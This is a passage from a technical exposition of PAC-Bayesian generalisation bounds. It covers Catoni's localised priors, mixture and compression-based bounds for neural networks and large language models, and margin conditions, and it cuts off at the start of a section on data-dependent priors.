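When the prior is supported on a countable set of rules and the posterior on a single rule, a weighted union bound is enough. Catoni reports that some detractors of the PAC-Bayesian approach concluded from this that it adds nothing essential to union bounds. He accepts the point about coded priors but rejects the conclusion. In his view, continuous priors and posteriors are worth having in their own right, and union bounds alone could hardly give his localised bounds or his bounds comparing two posteriors.

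Audibert (2010), in *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits*, worked out what the union bound loses for a spread-out posterior. Averaging the weighted union bound under ρ gives a penalty of KL(ρ,π) + H(ρ), where H is the Shannon entropy of the posterior. McAllester's bound replaces the entropy with a term of order ln n. In the earlier example with 1,024 equally weighted rules and a posterior spread over 256 of them, the divergence is 1.4 nats and the entropy is 5.5. Their sum is ln 1,024, the same as the penalty for picking one rule, so spreading the posterior does not reduce the union bound's penalty. For a continuous posterior, the entropy term diverges.

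The critics are wrong about the general case but right about a single coded rule, which is what most of the neural network bounds later in this section concern. These bounds need only elementary probability theory, and the hard part is finding a short code for a network that predicts well.

### Judging a prior by its mixture's predictions

Under log loss, there is a more direct way to assess a prior: let the mixture of all the rules predict, and measure its loss. Before each new example, the learner averages the rules' probabilities for the possible labels under the current Bayesian posterior, and after seeing the label it updates the posterior. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to the n labels that occurred yields the marginal likelihood Z, by the chain rule of probability. Z is at least π(h) times the likelihood of h, for any rule h. Taking logarithms,

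total log loss of the mixture ≤ total log loss of h + ln(1/π(h)).

This holds for every sequence of examples, with no assumption of independence, no δ and no λ.

For independent examples, one can turn this running total into a bound on the risk of a single predictor. Catoni covered the method in his July 2001 lectures at the Saint-Flour summer school, published in 2004. Let p₀, p₁, …, pₙ be the mixtures after 0, 1, …, n examples. The progressive mixture rule predicts with the average of all n + 1 of them. By Jensen's inequality, the log loss of this average is at most the average of their log losses. The expected loss of pᵢ on a fresh example equals its expected loss on example i + 1, which it hasn't seen either. So the expected risk of the progressive mixture is at most 1/(n+1) times the expected total loss on n + 1 examples, and therefore

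E[R(progressive mixture)] ≤ R(h) + ln(1/π(h))/(n+1) for every h.

With 1,024 equally weighted rules and n = 1,000, the excess over the best rule is at most 0.007 nats. A square-root bound for losses between 0 and 1 has a margin of at least 0.059 for the same number of rules.

Andrew Barron introduced this kind of averaging for density estimation. *Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation in Mixture Density Estimation by Maximum Likelihood* (2017) credits Catoni and Yuhong Yang with early risk bounds for it, which hold in expectation. *Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation* (2026) notes that progressive mixtures can be suboptimal when the guarantee must hold with high probability, as others have shown for squared loss. The bounds also compare the average only with the best single rule. In the earlier fair-coin example, the guarantee can't go below 1.20 nats, although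 an even mixture of the two rules achieves 0.69.

Information theorists have studied the choice of prior for the mixture as a problem in universal coding. A code can describe an outcome of probability q in about log₂(1/q) bits, so total log loss in bits is about the length of the compressed file. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the usual approach when the data come from an unknown member of a known class, which is to choose one distribution as a minimax approximation to every member and build the compressor for it. If that distribution is a mixture, the minimax prior is the one whose mixture has the smallest worst-case excess loss. For a finite list of M rules, equal weights minimise the worst-case value of ln(1/π(h)), which is then ln M.

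For continuous families, equal weights are usually not the best choice. Take 1,000 tosses of a coin with an unknown chance p of heads, and compare the mixture's log loss with that of the value of p that fits the tosses best in hindsight. With a uniform prior on p, the largest excess is 6.9 nats, when every toss lands the same way. Jeffreys' prior has a density proportional to 1/√(p(1−p)), which puts more weight near 0 and 1, and its largest excess is 4.0 nats. No method can guarantee less than 3.7 nats, the minimax value. If heads and tails come out even, the uniform prior is slightly better, at 3.2 nats against 3.7. Koolen notes in lecture slides that Bayesian mixtures in general can get very close to the minimax value.

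Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, applied the mixture argument to neural networks with real-valued parameters. He starts with a uniform prior over a large cube of parameter settings and picks a reference network w. Let C be minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of the cube that behaves like w, meaning that the log-probabilities agree with those of w to within ε bits on every possible input. For n binary labels, the expected total loss of the Bayesian mixture, in bits, is then at most

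the expected total loss of w + C + nε.

The proof drops all networks from the average except those that agree closely with w. If a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the cube agrees with w to within 0.001 bits per label, then the extra loss over 10,000 labels is at most 110 bits, or 0.011 bits per label.

Bushnaq is mainly interested in data that change. The inputs need not be independent or come from one distribution, so the bound still holds if a classifier of outdoor animal photos starts receiving indoor ones. The guarantee is limited, however, because the reference network has to predict well on both kinds of photo, and the mixture could still incur most of the 110 bits on the first few hundred indoor ones. The bound also applies to exact Bayesian averaging over all networks, and Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate C in practice, so it doesn't yet give a number for any real network.

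### From file length to prior

The length of a file is much easier to measure than the volume of a region in parameter space. Suppose a decoder turns strings of bits into rules, and no valid string is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−L(h)) over all rules is then at most 1, where L(h) is the length of the string for h. So these numbers can serve as prior weights, and a posterior that puts all its mass on h has a penalty of at most L(h) ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) builds on a theorem by Avrim Blum and John Langford that allows the weights to add up to less than 1.

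Papers on neural networks often call this the Solomonoff prior. Strictly, that prior uses the length of the shortest program that produces h, which nobody can compute. But any actual code gives an upper limit on that length and therefore a valid bound. Ordinary compressed files also need a few extra bits to mark where they end. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) uses a code for this in which an 80-bit file takes 91 bits, or 63 nats.

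The decoder can contain anything that doesn't depend on the sample, such as the network's architecture, its random starting point or an entire pretrained model, so the file only has to record what training changed. The learner can search for a compressible network in any way, because the bound depends only on the final file and the network's training error.

Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used this approach for image classifiers in 2022. They trained networks within a low-dimensional random subspace of the parameters, quantised the coordinates (rounded them to a few allowed values), and used the length of the compressed result in Catoni's bound. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues then gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including models with over 800 million parameters, in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). Subspace training alone was not enough,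 so they combined it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these early bounds were non-vacuous only for versions of GPT-2 so compressed that they wrote ungrammatical text. One reason was that each document counted as a single example. The 2024 paper instead counted tokens (words or pieces of words), which gave far larger samples and allowed milder compression. Its bounds extended to models with 70 billion parameters. Because tokens in a document depend on each other, these bounds apply to the expected loss on each token given the text before it.

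*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) objects that all these guarantees apply to the compressed model and may fail for the original. For instance, one of the 2024 bounds covers a version of LLaMA 2 with weights rounded to two bits. The objection is correct, but it matters less if people deploy the compressed version.

A non-vacuous bound can still be weak. For log loss, "non-vacuous" usually means that the bound is lower than the loss from giving every token the same probability. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), which measures complexity by counting internal features instead of bits, gives a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small. Uniform guessing would score 15.62, and the measured loss was 7.37.

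### Coding the training instead of the weights

Quantisation is limited because, at four bits per weight, the file grows in proportion to the model, however little the model has learned. An older alternative, prequential coding, transmits the training data, compressed with the model as it learns. The receiver repeats the training and ends up with the same network. The length of this code does not depend on the number of parameters, but the code includes all the unpredictable detail in the data.

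*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) leaves out most of that detail. At each step, a student model generates candidate batches of training data from its own distribution, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce. A teacher model, trained on real data, selects one of them so that the selected batch is distributed like the teacher's own output. The student trains on that batch, and the code records only which candidate was selected, so the receiver doesn't need the teacher. Recording the selection takes about KL(teacher, student) bits, so steps where the two models nearly agree add few bits.

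For models with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens, the code length per token was 10 to 100 times shorter than with prequential coding. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a compute-efficient ratio, the code used about one bit per parameter. The complexity per token is then (ln 2)/20 ≈ 0.035 nats, compared with 0.139 at four bits per parameter. The main term of the bound is this complexity multiplied by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it falls from 1.50 to 0.38 nats per token.

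The resulting bounds for models with up to about a billion parameters improve on the previous best, which Marc Finzi and colleagues obtained in 2025 with 4-bit weights. They are still better when Qiu and colleagues assume that rounding to four bits loses no accuracy. The bounds also improve as models grow, because the number of bits per parameter falls. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but the bound was best after about one pass through the data.

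The guarantee covers only the student, though the student's loss stays close to the teacher's. Calculating the length of the code takes about 2.33 times the computation of ordinary training. Producing the code could take far longer, since the encoder's running time grows exponentially with the divergence between teacher and student.

### Small updates to large models

A fine-tuned model can be compressed into a much shorter file, because the decoder already contains the pretrained model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked with the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a program checks each answer the model writes and rewards the correct ones. Even a fixed model's answers are random, so the proof treats the random numbers behind each answer as part of the input,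 which makes each model a deterministic function.

They first trained a teacher with standard LoRA, then trained a student to imitate it using TinyLoRA, which allows only a handful of adjustable numbers per weight matrix. Finally, they rounded each of these numbers to one of five values. The students' files were on average 14,796 times smaller than the teachers', and the students kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy. Training the small update by reinforcement learning without a teacher gave bounds 15% worse on average.

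Here the bound is a lower limit on accuracy. With δ = 0.05, it was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy across four domains (mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries). In the first three domains, the penalty for file length was 7–8 points. With the 456,285 mathematics problems, that corresponds to a file of roughly 6,000 bits. Imitation and rounding reduced accuracy by another 6–11 points relative to the teacher. For database queries, with 2.5 million examples, the losses totalled 8 points.

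Lamb and colleagues encoded the adjustable parameters of a fine-tuned model in 80 bits. They fine-tuned five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters as safety judges, which decide whether another model's response is safe. The most restricted version has one adjustable parameter for each of the model's 32 layers. Rounded to two bits each, these take 64 bits. Converting the rounded values back into parameters also requires a scale. A separate 16-bit scale for each layer adds 512 bits, for a total of 576, but sharing one scale across all layers reduces the total to 80.

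The saving matters most when there are few examples. The table shows their bound for an assumed training error of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, using the sizes of their smallest and largest datasets.

| File length | Bound with 792 examples | Bound with 300,567 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 0.27 | 0.107 |
| 576 bits | 0.59 | 0.117 |
| 800,000 bits | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The last row is about the length of the shortest file that standard LoRA produced on the largest dataset. Lamb and colleagues found that the bounds for standard LoRA were vacuous in every case, even with 300,000 examples. The version with a shared scale had the tightest bound in all 40 combinations of model, dataset and loss. On the largest dataset, BeaverTails, its bounds on the error rate ranged from 0.169 to 0.226, but its test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher than standard LoRA's.

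Most of that loss in accuracy comes from allowing so few adjustable numbers, since it was present before rounding. Rounding to two bits per number gave the best bounds on the two smaller datasets, but four bits were better on the two larger ones, where the extra errors from coarse rounding outweighed the small saving in length.

The pretrained model is part of the decoder, so it must not have been trained on the examples used for the bound. This can be hard to verify for public benchmarks. The certificate also covers only responses from the same source as the sample, so a new system prompt for the monitored model would require a new certificate.

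Holding out data can still give a tighter guarantee. If the user trains a judge on half of the 792 examples and it errs on 10% of the other half, the exact binomial bound on its error rate is about 0.13, compared with 0.27 for the 80-bit file. Lamb and colleagues prefer the compression bound because it allows training on all the labelled examples and links the guarantee to a property of the learned update, whereas a test-set bound depends only on the error count and the sample size.

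## Priors centred on the unknown risk: Catoni's localisation

Nets and codes spread prior weight over the whole model because nobody knows in advance where the good rules are. A localised prior πᵦ favours the good rules. It is a flat prior π reweighted by exp(−βR), where R is the true risk and β ≥ 0 sets how strongly the prior favours low risk. As explained earlier, such a prior is valid, but neither it nor a posterior's divergence from it can be calculated. Catoni instead bounds the divergence by quantities that the learner can observe.

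Catoni arrives at πᵦ from the average posterior, which is the prior that gives the smallest bound for a given learner. If the learner uses the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature λ, each sample gives a distribution concentrated on the rules that did well on that sample. Different samples favour slightly different rules, so the average is more spread out than the individual posteriors. Catoni guesses that it looks like πᵦ for some β smaller than λ. If the guess is poor, the bounds still hold but are looser.

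### Replacing the unknown divergence

Write Gᵦ for the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature β, which is π reweighted by exp(−βr). It is the observable counterpart of πᵦ. For any posterior ρ, the definitions give

KL(ρ,πᵦ) = KL(ρ,π) + βρ(R) + ln π[exp(−βR)],

KL(ρ,Gᵦ) = KL(ρ,π) + βρ(r) + ln π[exp(−βr)].

Subtract the second line from the first:

KL(ρ,πᵦ) = KL(ρ,Gᵦ) + β[ρ(R) − ρ(r)] + ln π[exp(−βR)] − ln π[exp(−βr)].

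The learner can in principle compute KL(ρ,Gᵦ). The difference of the two logarithms has an expectation of at most zero, because ln π[exp(−βr)] is a convex function of r and the expectation of r is R. Therefore

E[KL(ρ,πᵦ)] ≤ E[KL(ρ,Gᵦ)] + β(E[ρ(R)] − E[ρ(r)]).

This looks circular, since the true risk that we want to bound is now on the right-hand side. But it has the coefficient β there, and in the bound itself it has a coefficient close to λ, which is larger. Putting the inequality into the bound in expectation, with πᵦ as the prior, gives

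λΦ(E[ρ(R)]) ≤ (λ − β)E[ρ(r)] + βE[ρ(R)] + E[KL(ρ,Gᵦ)].

Now move βE[ρ(R)] to the left. Since Φ is convex, it lies above its tangent at zero, so λΦ(p) ≥ n(1 − exp(−λ/n))p. The result is the linear form of Catoni's Theorem 1.3.1:

E[ρ(R)] ≤ ( (λ − β)E[ρ(r)] + E[KL(ρ,Gᵦ)] ) / ( n(1 − exp(−λ/n)) − β ),

as long as the denominator is positive. With λ = 2β and β < n/2, it simplifies to

E[ρ(R)] ≤ E[ρ(r) + KL(ρ,Gᵦ)/β] / (1 − 2β/n).

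If the learner uses Gᵦ itself as its posterior, the divergence disappears. This is Corollary 1.3.2:

E[Gᵦ(r)] ≤ E[Gᵦ(R)] ≤ E[Gᵦ(r)] / (1 − 2β/n).

The lower limit follows from the fact that KL(ρ,πᵦ) can't be negative.

The drawback of localisation is a larger multiplying factor. For small β/n, the ordinary bound at λ = β multiplies the sum of the training error and the divergence term by about 1/(1 − β/(2n)), while the localised bound multiplies the training error alone by 1/(1 − 2β/n). Suppose that n = 1,000, β = 100, and Gᵦ has an average training error of 0.2 and an average divergence of 10 nats from the flat prior. The localised bound is then 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the ordinary bound is 0.311 at λ = 100 and 0.260 at its best λ. For colder posteriors the localised bound's factor soon becomes too large, reaching 2 at β = n/4.

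Audibert describes localisation as a way to reduce both the complexity term and the influence of the particular prior. The second effect appears in the brightness-threshold example. If the flat prior covers an interval a million times wider than the one containing all the brightnesses, the divergence of the learner's posterior from the flat prior grows by ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats. But the useless thresholds have a training error near one half, so at β = 100 the reweighting shrinks their weight by a factor of about e⁵⁰ relative to a perfect threshold. Gᵦ and the localised bound therefore hardly change.

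### A bound for a single sample

A guarantee with probability 1−δ is harder to prove, because the difference of the two logarithms is at most zero on average but can be positive on a particular sample. The proof therefore has to control both this difference and the gap between true and empirical risk for the learner's posterior.

For the second, Catoni changes the prior slightly. He reweights π by exp(−βΦ₋(R)) instead of exp(−βR), where

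Φ₋(p) = (n/β) ln(1 + (exp(β/n) − 1)p).

This is the function Φ with −β/n in place of λ/n. It lies a little above p where Φ lies a little below, and it is exactly what bounds the exponential moment of +βr(h) for a single rule: E[exp(βr(h))] ≤ exp(βΦ₋(R(h))). Call the new prior π̄. By the change-of-measure inequality,

π[exp(−βΦ₋(R))] / π[exp(−βr)] ≤ exp( β[π̄(r) − π̄(Φ₋(R))] ).

Since π̄ doesn't depend on the sample, Jensen's inequality and the single-rule moment show that the right-hand side has expectation at most 1. The basic PAC-Bayesian inequality applies directly to the first quantity, because it holds for π̄ as for any other prior.

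A union bound could combine the two inequalities, at a cost of 2 ln(2/δ). Catoni instead multiplies the two exponentials and applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the square root of the product, which brings the cost down to 2 ln(1/δ). With probability at least 1−δ, for every ρ simultaneously,

λΦ(ρ(R)) − βΦ₋(ρ(R)) ≤ (λ − β)ρ(r) + KL(ρ,Gᵦ) + 2 ln(1/δ).

Solving a quadratic equation for ρ(R) gives Theorem 1.3.7. Theorem 1.3.5 gives a lower bound on ρ(R), and its proof uses only the second exponential inequality. Two companion theorems cover a single rule drawn from the posterior.

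As an example, let n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, and suppose the Gibbs posterior at β = 100 has a training error of 0.2. By Theorem 1.3.7 with λ = 431, its average true risk is at most 0.284, and by Theorem 1.3.5 it is at least 0.148. Unlike the ordinary bound, neither of these depends on the posterior's divergence from the flat prior. With the best λ, the ordinary bound is 0.274 for a divergence of 10 nats and 0.298 for 20, and it equals the localised upper bound at about 14.

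### Removing the logarithm

Earlier, the rate at which a Gibbs posterior approaches the best rule contained a logarithm, because an integral over inverse temperatures started at zero. A localised prior starts the integral at β. Let p be the average true risk of the Gibbs posterior at inverse temperature λ, with the expectation over samples, and let M(γ) again be the average true risk under the flat prior reweighted by exp(−γR). The steps that led to the earlier rate now give

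λΦ(p) − βp ≤ ∫ᵦ^λ M(γ) dγ ≤ (λ − β)R\* + d ln(λ/β),

where R\* is the lowest true risk in the model and d is Catoni's dimension with no margin. Without localisation the last term was d ln(eλ/d), which grows with the sample because the best λ does. With λ = 2β it is 0.69d however large the sample is. For d = 10, n = 100,000 and R\* = 0.2, the best λ without localisation is about 9,200, so the complexity term is 78 nats. The localised term is 6.9.

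The calculation is short in the Hoeffding version that Alquier teaches, where p − λ/(8n) replaces Φ(p). Setting λ = 2β and dividing by λ − β gives

p ≤ R\* + (2 ln 2)d/λ + λ/(4n).

The best λ is √(8 ln 2 · dn), and the excess risk is then at most √(2 ln 2 · d/n), or about 1.18√(d/n). The unlocalised rate was of order √(d ln(n/d)/n).

The average divergence from πᵦ is at least the mutual information, so any upper bound on the divergence also bounds the mutual information. Alquier regards mutual-information bounds as a rediscovery of localisation. He writes that as a reviewer he very often had to reject papers on PAC-Bayesian bounds because they re-proved known results, and that the field still seemed to ignore many of the techniques in Catoni's monograph.

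### Does it help with 1,000 examples?

Catoni illustrates the localised rate with a dimension of 10, a best risk of 0.2 and 1,000 examples. His simplified formula,

R\* + 4d/n + 2√( 2dR\*/n + 4d²/n² ),

gives 0.373. The unlocalised Corollary 1.2.5 gives 0.348 for the same problem, which suggests that localisation only pays off for larger samples. But the comparison isn't fair. The formula fixes λ at 2β, replaces the curve Φ by its tangent at zero, and bounds M over the whole range from β to 2β by its value at β. Corollary 1.2.5 makes none of these simplifications. The table shows what happens without them.

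| Bound on the average true risk | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Not localised, best λ | 0.348 | 0.216 |
| Localised, simplified formula | 0.373 | 0.213 |
| Localised, Hoeffding version with λ = 2β | 0.318 | 0.212 |
| Localised, exact Φ, best β and λ | 0.299 | 0.209 |

The last row uses β ≈ 100 and λ ≈ 375 for the smaller sample. Its bound can never be worse than the first row's, because β = 0 is allowed and recovers the unlocalised bound. So localisation already helps at n = 1,000, and the apparent loss comes from the simplifications.

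Catoni nevertheless advises practitioners to try the simplest bounds first, because the more elaborate ones have looser constants and tend to be tighter only when the sample is large compared with the complexity of the model. He expects samples of images, speech or DNA to be small in this sense.

The advice makes more sense for guarantees computed from data than for the rates in the table. At δ = 0.01, the confidence term doubles from 4.6 to 9.2 nats. The user must also fix two numbers in advance instead of one. The seven-value grid from before gives 21 pairs with β < λ, and sharing δ among them adds 6.1 nats, compared with 1.9 for the ordinary bound. These extra nats matter little for a posterior 50 nats away from the flat prior, but they can outweigh the benefit for one only 10 nats away.

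The tightness of the localised bound also depends on how far it is simplified. Suppose the empirical dimension is 10 and the lowest training error is 0.2, with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01. Catoni gets 0.332 from the exact form of Theorem 1.3.7, which requires solving a quadratic equation, and 0.372 from the theorem's linear form. A corollary that he gives "for the sake of its simplicity" yields 0.475 for a hotter Gibbs posterior. The unlocalised bound based on the same empirical dimension is 0.355 at its best λ, so localisation gives a tighter bound here only in the exact form.

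### Choosing between several models

Localisation favours rules with a low risk, but this doesn't single out the right model when the learner has a family of models of different sizes. If the models are nested, so that each contains the one before, the lowest training error is in the largest model, even if that model is too large to be a good choice.

One could put a single prior on the union of the models and localise that. Catoni examines the resulting Gibbs posterior with a rough calculation that he calls "fanciful but typical". Large models have many poor rules, which lowers their total weight by a factor that depends on the temperature. When he sums the contributions of all the models, each dimension again comes with a logarithm of λ, as if there had been no localisation.

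His remedy is partial localisation. Within each model he uses a localised prior, and over the models he keeps an ordinary prior μ. The learner chooses a posterior ν over models and a posterior ρ within each one, and by Theorem 1.3.10 the penalty is the average of KL(ρ,Gᵦ) plus 2KL(ν,μ). For a learner that settles on model m and uses a Gibbs posterior there, the complexity terms come to at most

d(m) ln(λ/β) + 2 ln(1/μ(m)),

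where d(m) is the empirical dimension of that model. The first term has no logarithm of the sample size, and the second is the price of choosing.

With 1,000 equally weighted models, that penalty is 13.8 nats, even if 990 of the models are obviously bad. Two-step localisation also replaces μ with a prior that gives more weight to good models. Theorem 1.3.15 replaces ln(1/μ(m)) with the logarithm of a sum over all models. Each model's contribution to the sum shrinks exponentially as its training error and dimension rise above those of the chosen model. If ten models are equally good and the other 990 are far worse, this logarithm is ln 10 ≈ 2.3 instead of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9.

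Two-step localisation has larger constants, though. The factor in front of the logarithm rises from 2 to at least 3, and the confidence term rises from 2 ln(1/δ) to at least 4 ln(4/δ). In the example, at δ = 0.01, the two terms sum to at least 6.9 + 24.0 = 30.9 nats for two-step localisation and 13.8 + 9.2 = 23.0 nats for partial localisation. With ten good models, the two-step version can give the smaller total only if there are more than about 50,000 models overall. Catoni notes that a more laborious proof would replace ln(4/δ) by ln(1/δ), which would lower this threshold to about 3,000.

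### Comparing rules on the same examples

When the best rule in the model makes errors, all the bounds so far have a margin of order 1/√n. No method can estimate ρ(R) much more precisely than √(ρ(R)/n), because the proportion of errors on a sample fluctuates by that much. But choosing a good rule only requires comparing rules, not estimating the error rate of each.

Suppose that two rules have true risks of 0.20 and 0.21, and that on 3% of examples one rule errs and the other does not. On a sample of 1,000 examples, the training error of the first rule has a standard deviation of 0.013. The difference between the two training errors has a standard deviation of only 0.0055, because on the other 97% of examples the rules are either both right or both wrong. If the rules erred independently, the difference would have a standard deviation of 0.018.

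Relative bounds limit ρ(R) − R\* instead of ρ(R), and they replace the variance of a single rule's loss with the probability that exactly one of two rules errs. Catoni credits the first PAC-Bayesian bounds of this kind to the 2004 doctoral thesis of Audibert, who used them to design learners with the best possible worst-case rates.

How much they help depends on whether rules that are nearly as good as the best one also make nearly the same errors. The margin condition of Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov is a way of assuming that they do. Let D(h,h\*) be the probability that h and the best rule h\* give different labels. The condition says that for some c > 0 and κ ≥ 1, and for every rule h in the model,

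R(h) − R\* ≥ c · D(h,h\*)^κ.

A rule that often disagrees with h\* must therefore be clearly worse. In the brightness-threshold example, suppose brightness is uniform between 0 and 1 and a random 10% of the pictures are mislabelled. A wrong threshold misclassifies every picture between it and the correct threshold. The labels agree with the wrong threshold on a tenth of these pictures and with the correct one on the other nine tenths, so the wrong threshold's excess risk is 0.8D. The condition holds with κ = 1 and c = 0.8. If the probability of "sea bass" instead rises smoothly through one half at the correct threshold, the labels of pictures near it are almost coin tosses, so a slightly wrong threshold adds little risk, and κ = 2.

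For κ = 1, the relative and localised bound on the Gibbs posterior has the form

E[G(R)] − R\* ≤ d ln(λ/β) / ( λ − λ²/(2cn) − β ),

where G is the Gibbs posterior at λ and d is a number for which M(γ) − R\* ≤ d/γ at every γ. The risk R\* has dropped out of the right-hand side. With λ = cn/2 and β = cn/4, the denominator is cn/8 and the excess is at most 5.55d/(cn). In the mislabelled example d = 1, which gives 0.0069 for n = 1,000 and 0.00007 for n = 100,000. The localised bound without the comparison, at its best β and λ, gives an excess of 0.0225 and 0.0021.

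Catoni's Corollary 1.4.7 covers all κ. With a suitable λ,

E[G(R)] − R\* ≤ (2 − 1/κ) (κc)^(−1/(2κ−1)) (8 ln 2 · d/n)^(κ/(2κ−1)).

The exponent of n is 1 for κ = 1 and 2/3 for κ = 2, and it falls towards 1/2 as κ grows. A hundred times as much data reduces the bound by a factor of 100 when κ = 1, about 22 when κ = 2, and about 10 when κ is very large. No learner can achieve a better worst-case exponent under these assumptions.

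Wang and Yang's rate for singular models is of order τ ln(n)/n. It contains the same logarithm because their integral also starts at infinite temperature. Localisation is a natural way to try to remove the logarithm.

Corollary 1.4.7 is hard to apply because the right λ depends on d, c and κ, which depend on the unknown distribution. Catoni first tries to estimate the margin from data. He compares each rule with the best-fitting one and finds the rule whose errors differ most relative to its extra training error. This worst case over a whole model can be very pessimistic, and he concedes that the approach may be unsafe for very complex models, so he develops another method.

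### The effective temperature of a posterior

The average true risk M(β) of the localised prior falls steadily as β grows, from the flat prior's average towards R\*. Any posterior's average true risk therefore corresponds to some point on this curve. (If it is higher than the flat prior's, the point has a negative β.) Catoni defines the effective temperature T of a posterior ρ by

ρ(R) = M(1/T).

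A low effective temperature means a low true risk. The effective temperature depends on the true risk and can differ from the temperature the learner used. If a learner cools its Gibbs posterior so far that it overfits, the effective temperature can rise.

Although neither ρ(R) nor the curve M is observable to the precision we want, the learner can bound the difference ρ(R) − M(β) precisely, because it compares two distributions on the same examples. Theorem 2.1.3 provides a computable number B(ρ,β,γ) such that if B ≤ 0, then ρ(R) ≤ M(β). Here γ is a further inverse temperature, chosen from a grid along with β. B depends on the training errors of ρ and of Gibbs posteriors at two other temperatures, the divergence of ρ from one of those posteriors, and how often pairs of rules drawn from these distributions differ in their errors on the sample.

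To use the theorem, the learner finds the largest β for which some γ gives B ≤ 0. Call it β̂(ρ). With probability at least 1−δ, for all posteriors at once,

ρ(R) ≤ M(β̂(ρ)).

Suppose β̂ is 100 for one posterior and 40 for another. The values of M(100) and M(40) are unknown, but M(100) is known to be lower, so the learner chooses the first posterior. With mislabelled thresholds, M(100) is at most R\* + 0.01, but someone who doesn't know the dimension can't turn β̂ into an error rate. The method is for choosing a posterior, and a certificate for that posterior has to come from one of the earlier bounds.

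Catoni applies it to the choice of temperature. The learner goes through a grid of powers of 2, computes β̂ for the Gibbs posterior at each, and keeps the one with the largest value. Corollary 2.1.17 says that for n large enough, with probability at least 1−δ, the excess risk of the chosen posterior is at most a constant times

c^(−1/(2κ−1)) [1 + (B′/d) ln(ln(n)/δ)]^(2κ/(2κ−1)) (d/n)^(κ/(2κ−1)),

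where B′ is another constant. This is the rate of Corollary 1.4.7, apart from a power of ln ln n, and the learner achieves it without knowing d, c or κ. Statisticians call such a method adaptive.

This is the strongest result on rates in the first half of the monograph, but also the furthest from giving a usable number. The theorem's constants are universal but unspecified, and the threshold for "large enough" can depend on the unknown distribution. A user could still run the procedure, since B has explicit constants, but would have to sample from Gibbs posteriors at many temperatures and estimate exponential averages under each.

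A second method compares two posteriors with each other, using the localised prior only as an intermediate step. The posteriors may belong to different models, so the method also works for model selection. Catoni proves slightly stronger results for it, but the algorithm is more complicated.

### A closed form for the Gibbs posterior

Guy Lever, François Laviolette and John Shawe-Taylor returned to the localised prior in papers from 2010 and 2013. They combined it with the binary KL bound and looked for an upper bound on the divergence of Gᵦ from πᵦ that depends only on β, n and δ. The version below uses Hoeffding's inequality instead, so its constants differ from theirs.

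Both distributions are reweightings of the same flat prior, and their log ratio is β(R − r) plus a constant. The constant cancels when we add the two divergences:

KL(Gᵦ,πᵦ) + KL(πᵦ,Gᵦ) = β[Gᵦ(R) − Gᵦ(r)] + β[πᵦ(r) − πᵦ(R)].

The last bracket concerns a distribution that doesn't depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality limits it to √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), with failure probability δ/2. The first bracket is the amount by which the learner's training error underestimates its true risk. The Hoeffding version of the PAC-Bayesian bound, with πᵦ as the prior and λ = 2β, limits it in terms of KL(Gᵦ,πᵦ) itself. Dropping KL(πᵦ,Gᵦ), which is never negative, and solving for the other divergence gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

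KL(Gᵦ,πᵦ) ≤ ( β/√(2n) + √(ln(2/δ)) )².

The limit no longer includes the flat prior or the number of parameters. At δ = 0.01 and n = 1,000, it is 9.1 nats for β = √n ≈ 32 and 20.6 nats for β = 100, whether the model is a set of thresholds or a neural network with a million weights. The same reasoning in expectation shows that the average true risk of Gᵦ exceeds its average training error by at most β/(2n). For β = 100 and an average training error of 0.2, the average true risk is therefore at most 0.25, the same value as in Corollary 1.3.2.

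Like Maurer's bound that holds for any data, this one must be loose at low temperatures because it also has to cover random labels. At β = n = 1,000 the bound is 608 nats, far too large for a useful guarantee. The closed form mainly shows that high-temperature posteriors can't overfit much, but a temperature high enough to make the bound useful may also prevent the posterior from fitting the data well.

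Catoni's own bounds also apply to posteriors other than Gᵦ, such as a Gaussian around the weights of a trained network. The learner then has to compute KL(ρ,Gᵦ), which contains the term ln π[exp(−βr)]. This is the logarithm of an average over the whole flat prior, and almost all of that average comes from a tiny fraction of the rules, which makes it very hard to estimate for a large network. The term is never positive, so replacing it by zero keeps the bound valid. But the right-hand side of the high-probability bound then becomes λρ(r) + KL(ρ,π) + 2 ln(1/δ), which contains the full divergence from the flat prior and is worse than the ordinary bound.

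## Priors learned from part of the data

Catoni's localised prior puts more weight on rules with low true risk, but calculating it requires knowing the true risk. Training a prior on data is a more direct way to find good rules. But if the bound uses the same sample, the proof fails at the step that swaps two averages, E[π(exp U)] = π(E[exp U]). There are at least three ways to let the prior use data and keep the guarantee.

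### Splitting, grids and privacy

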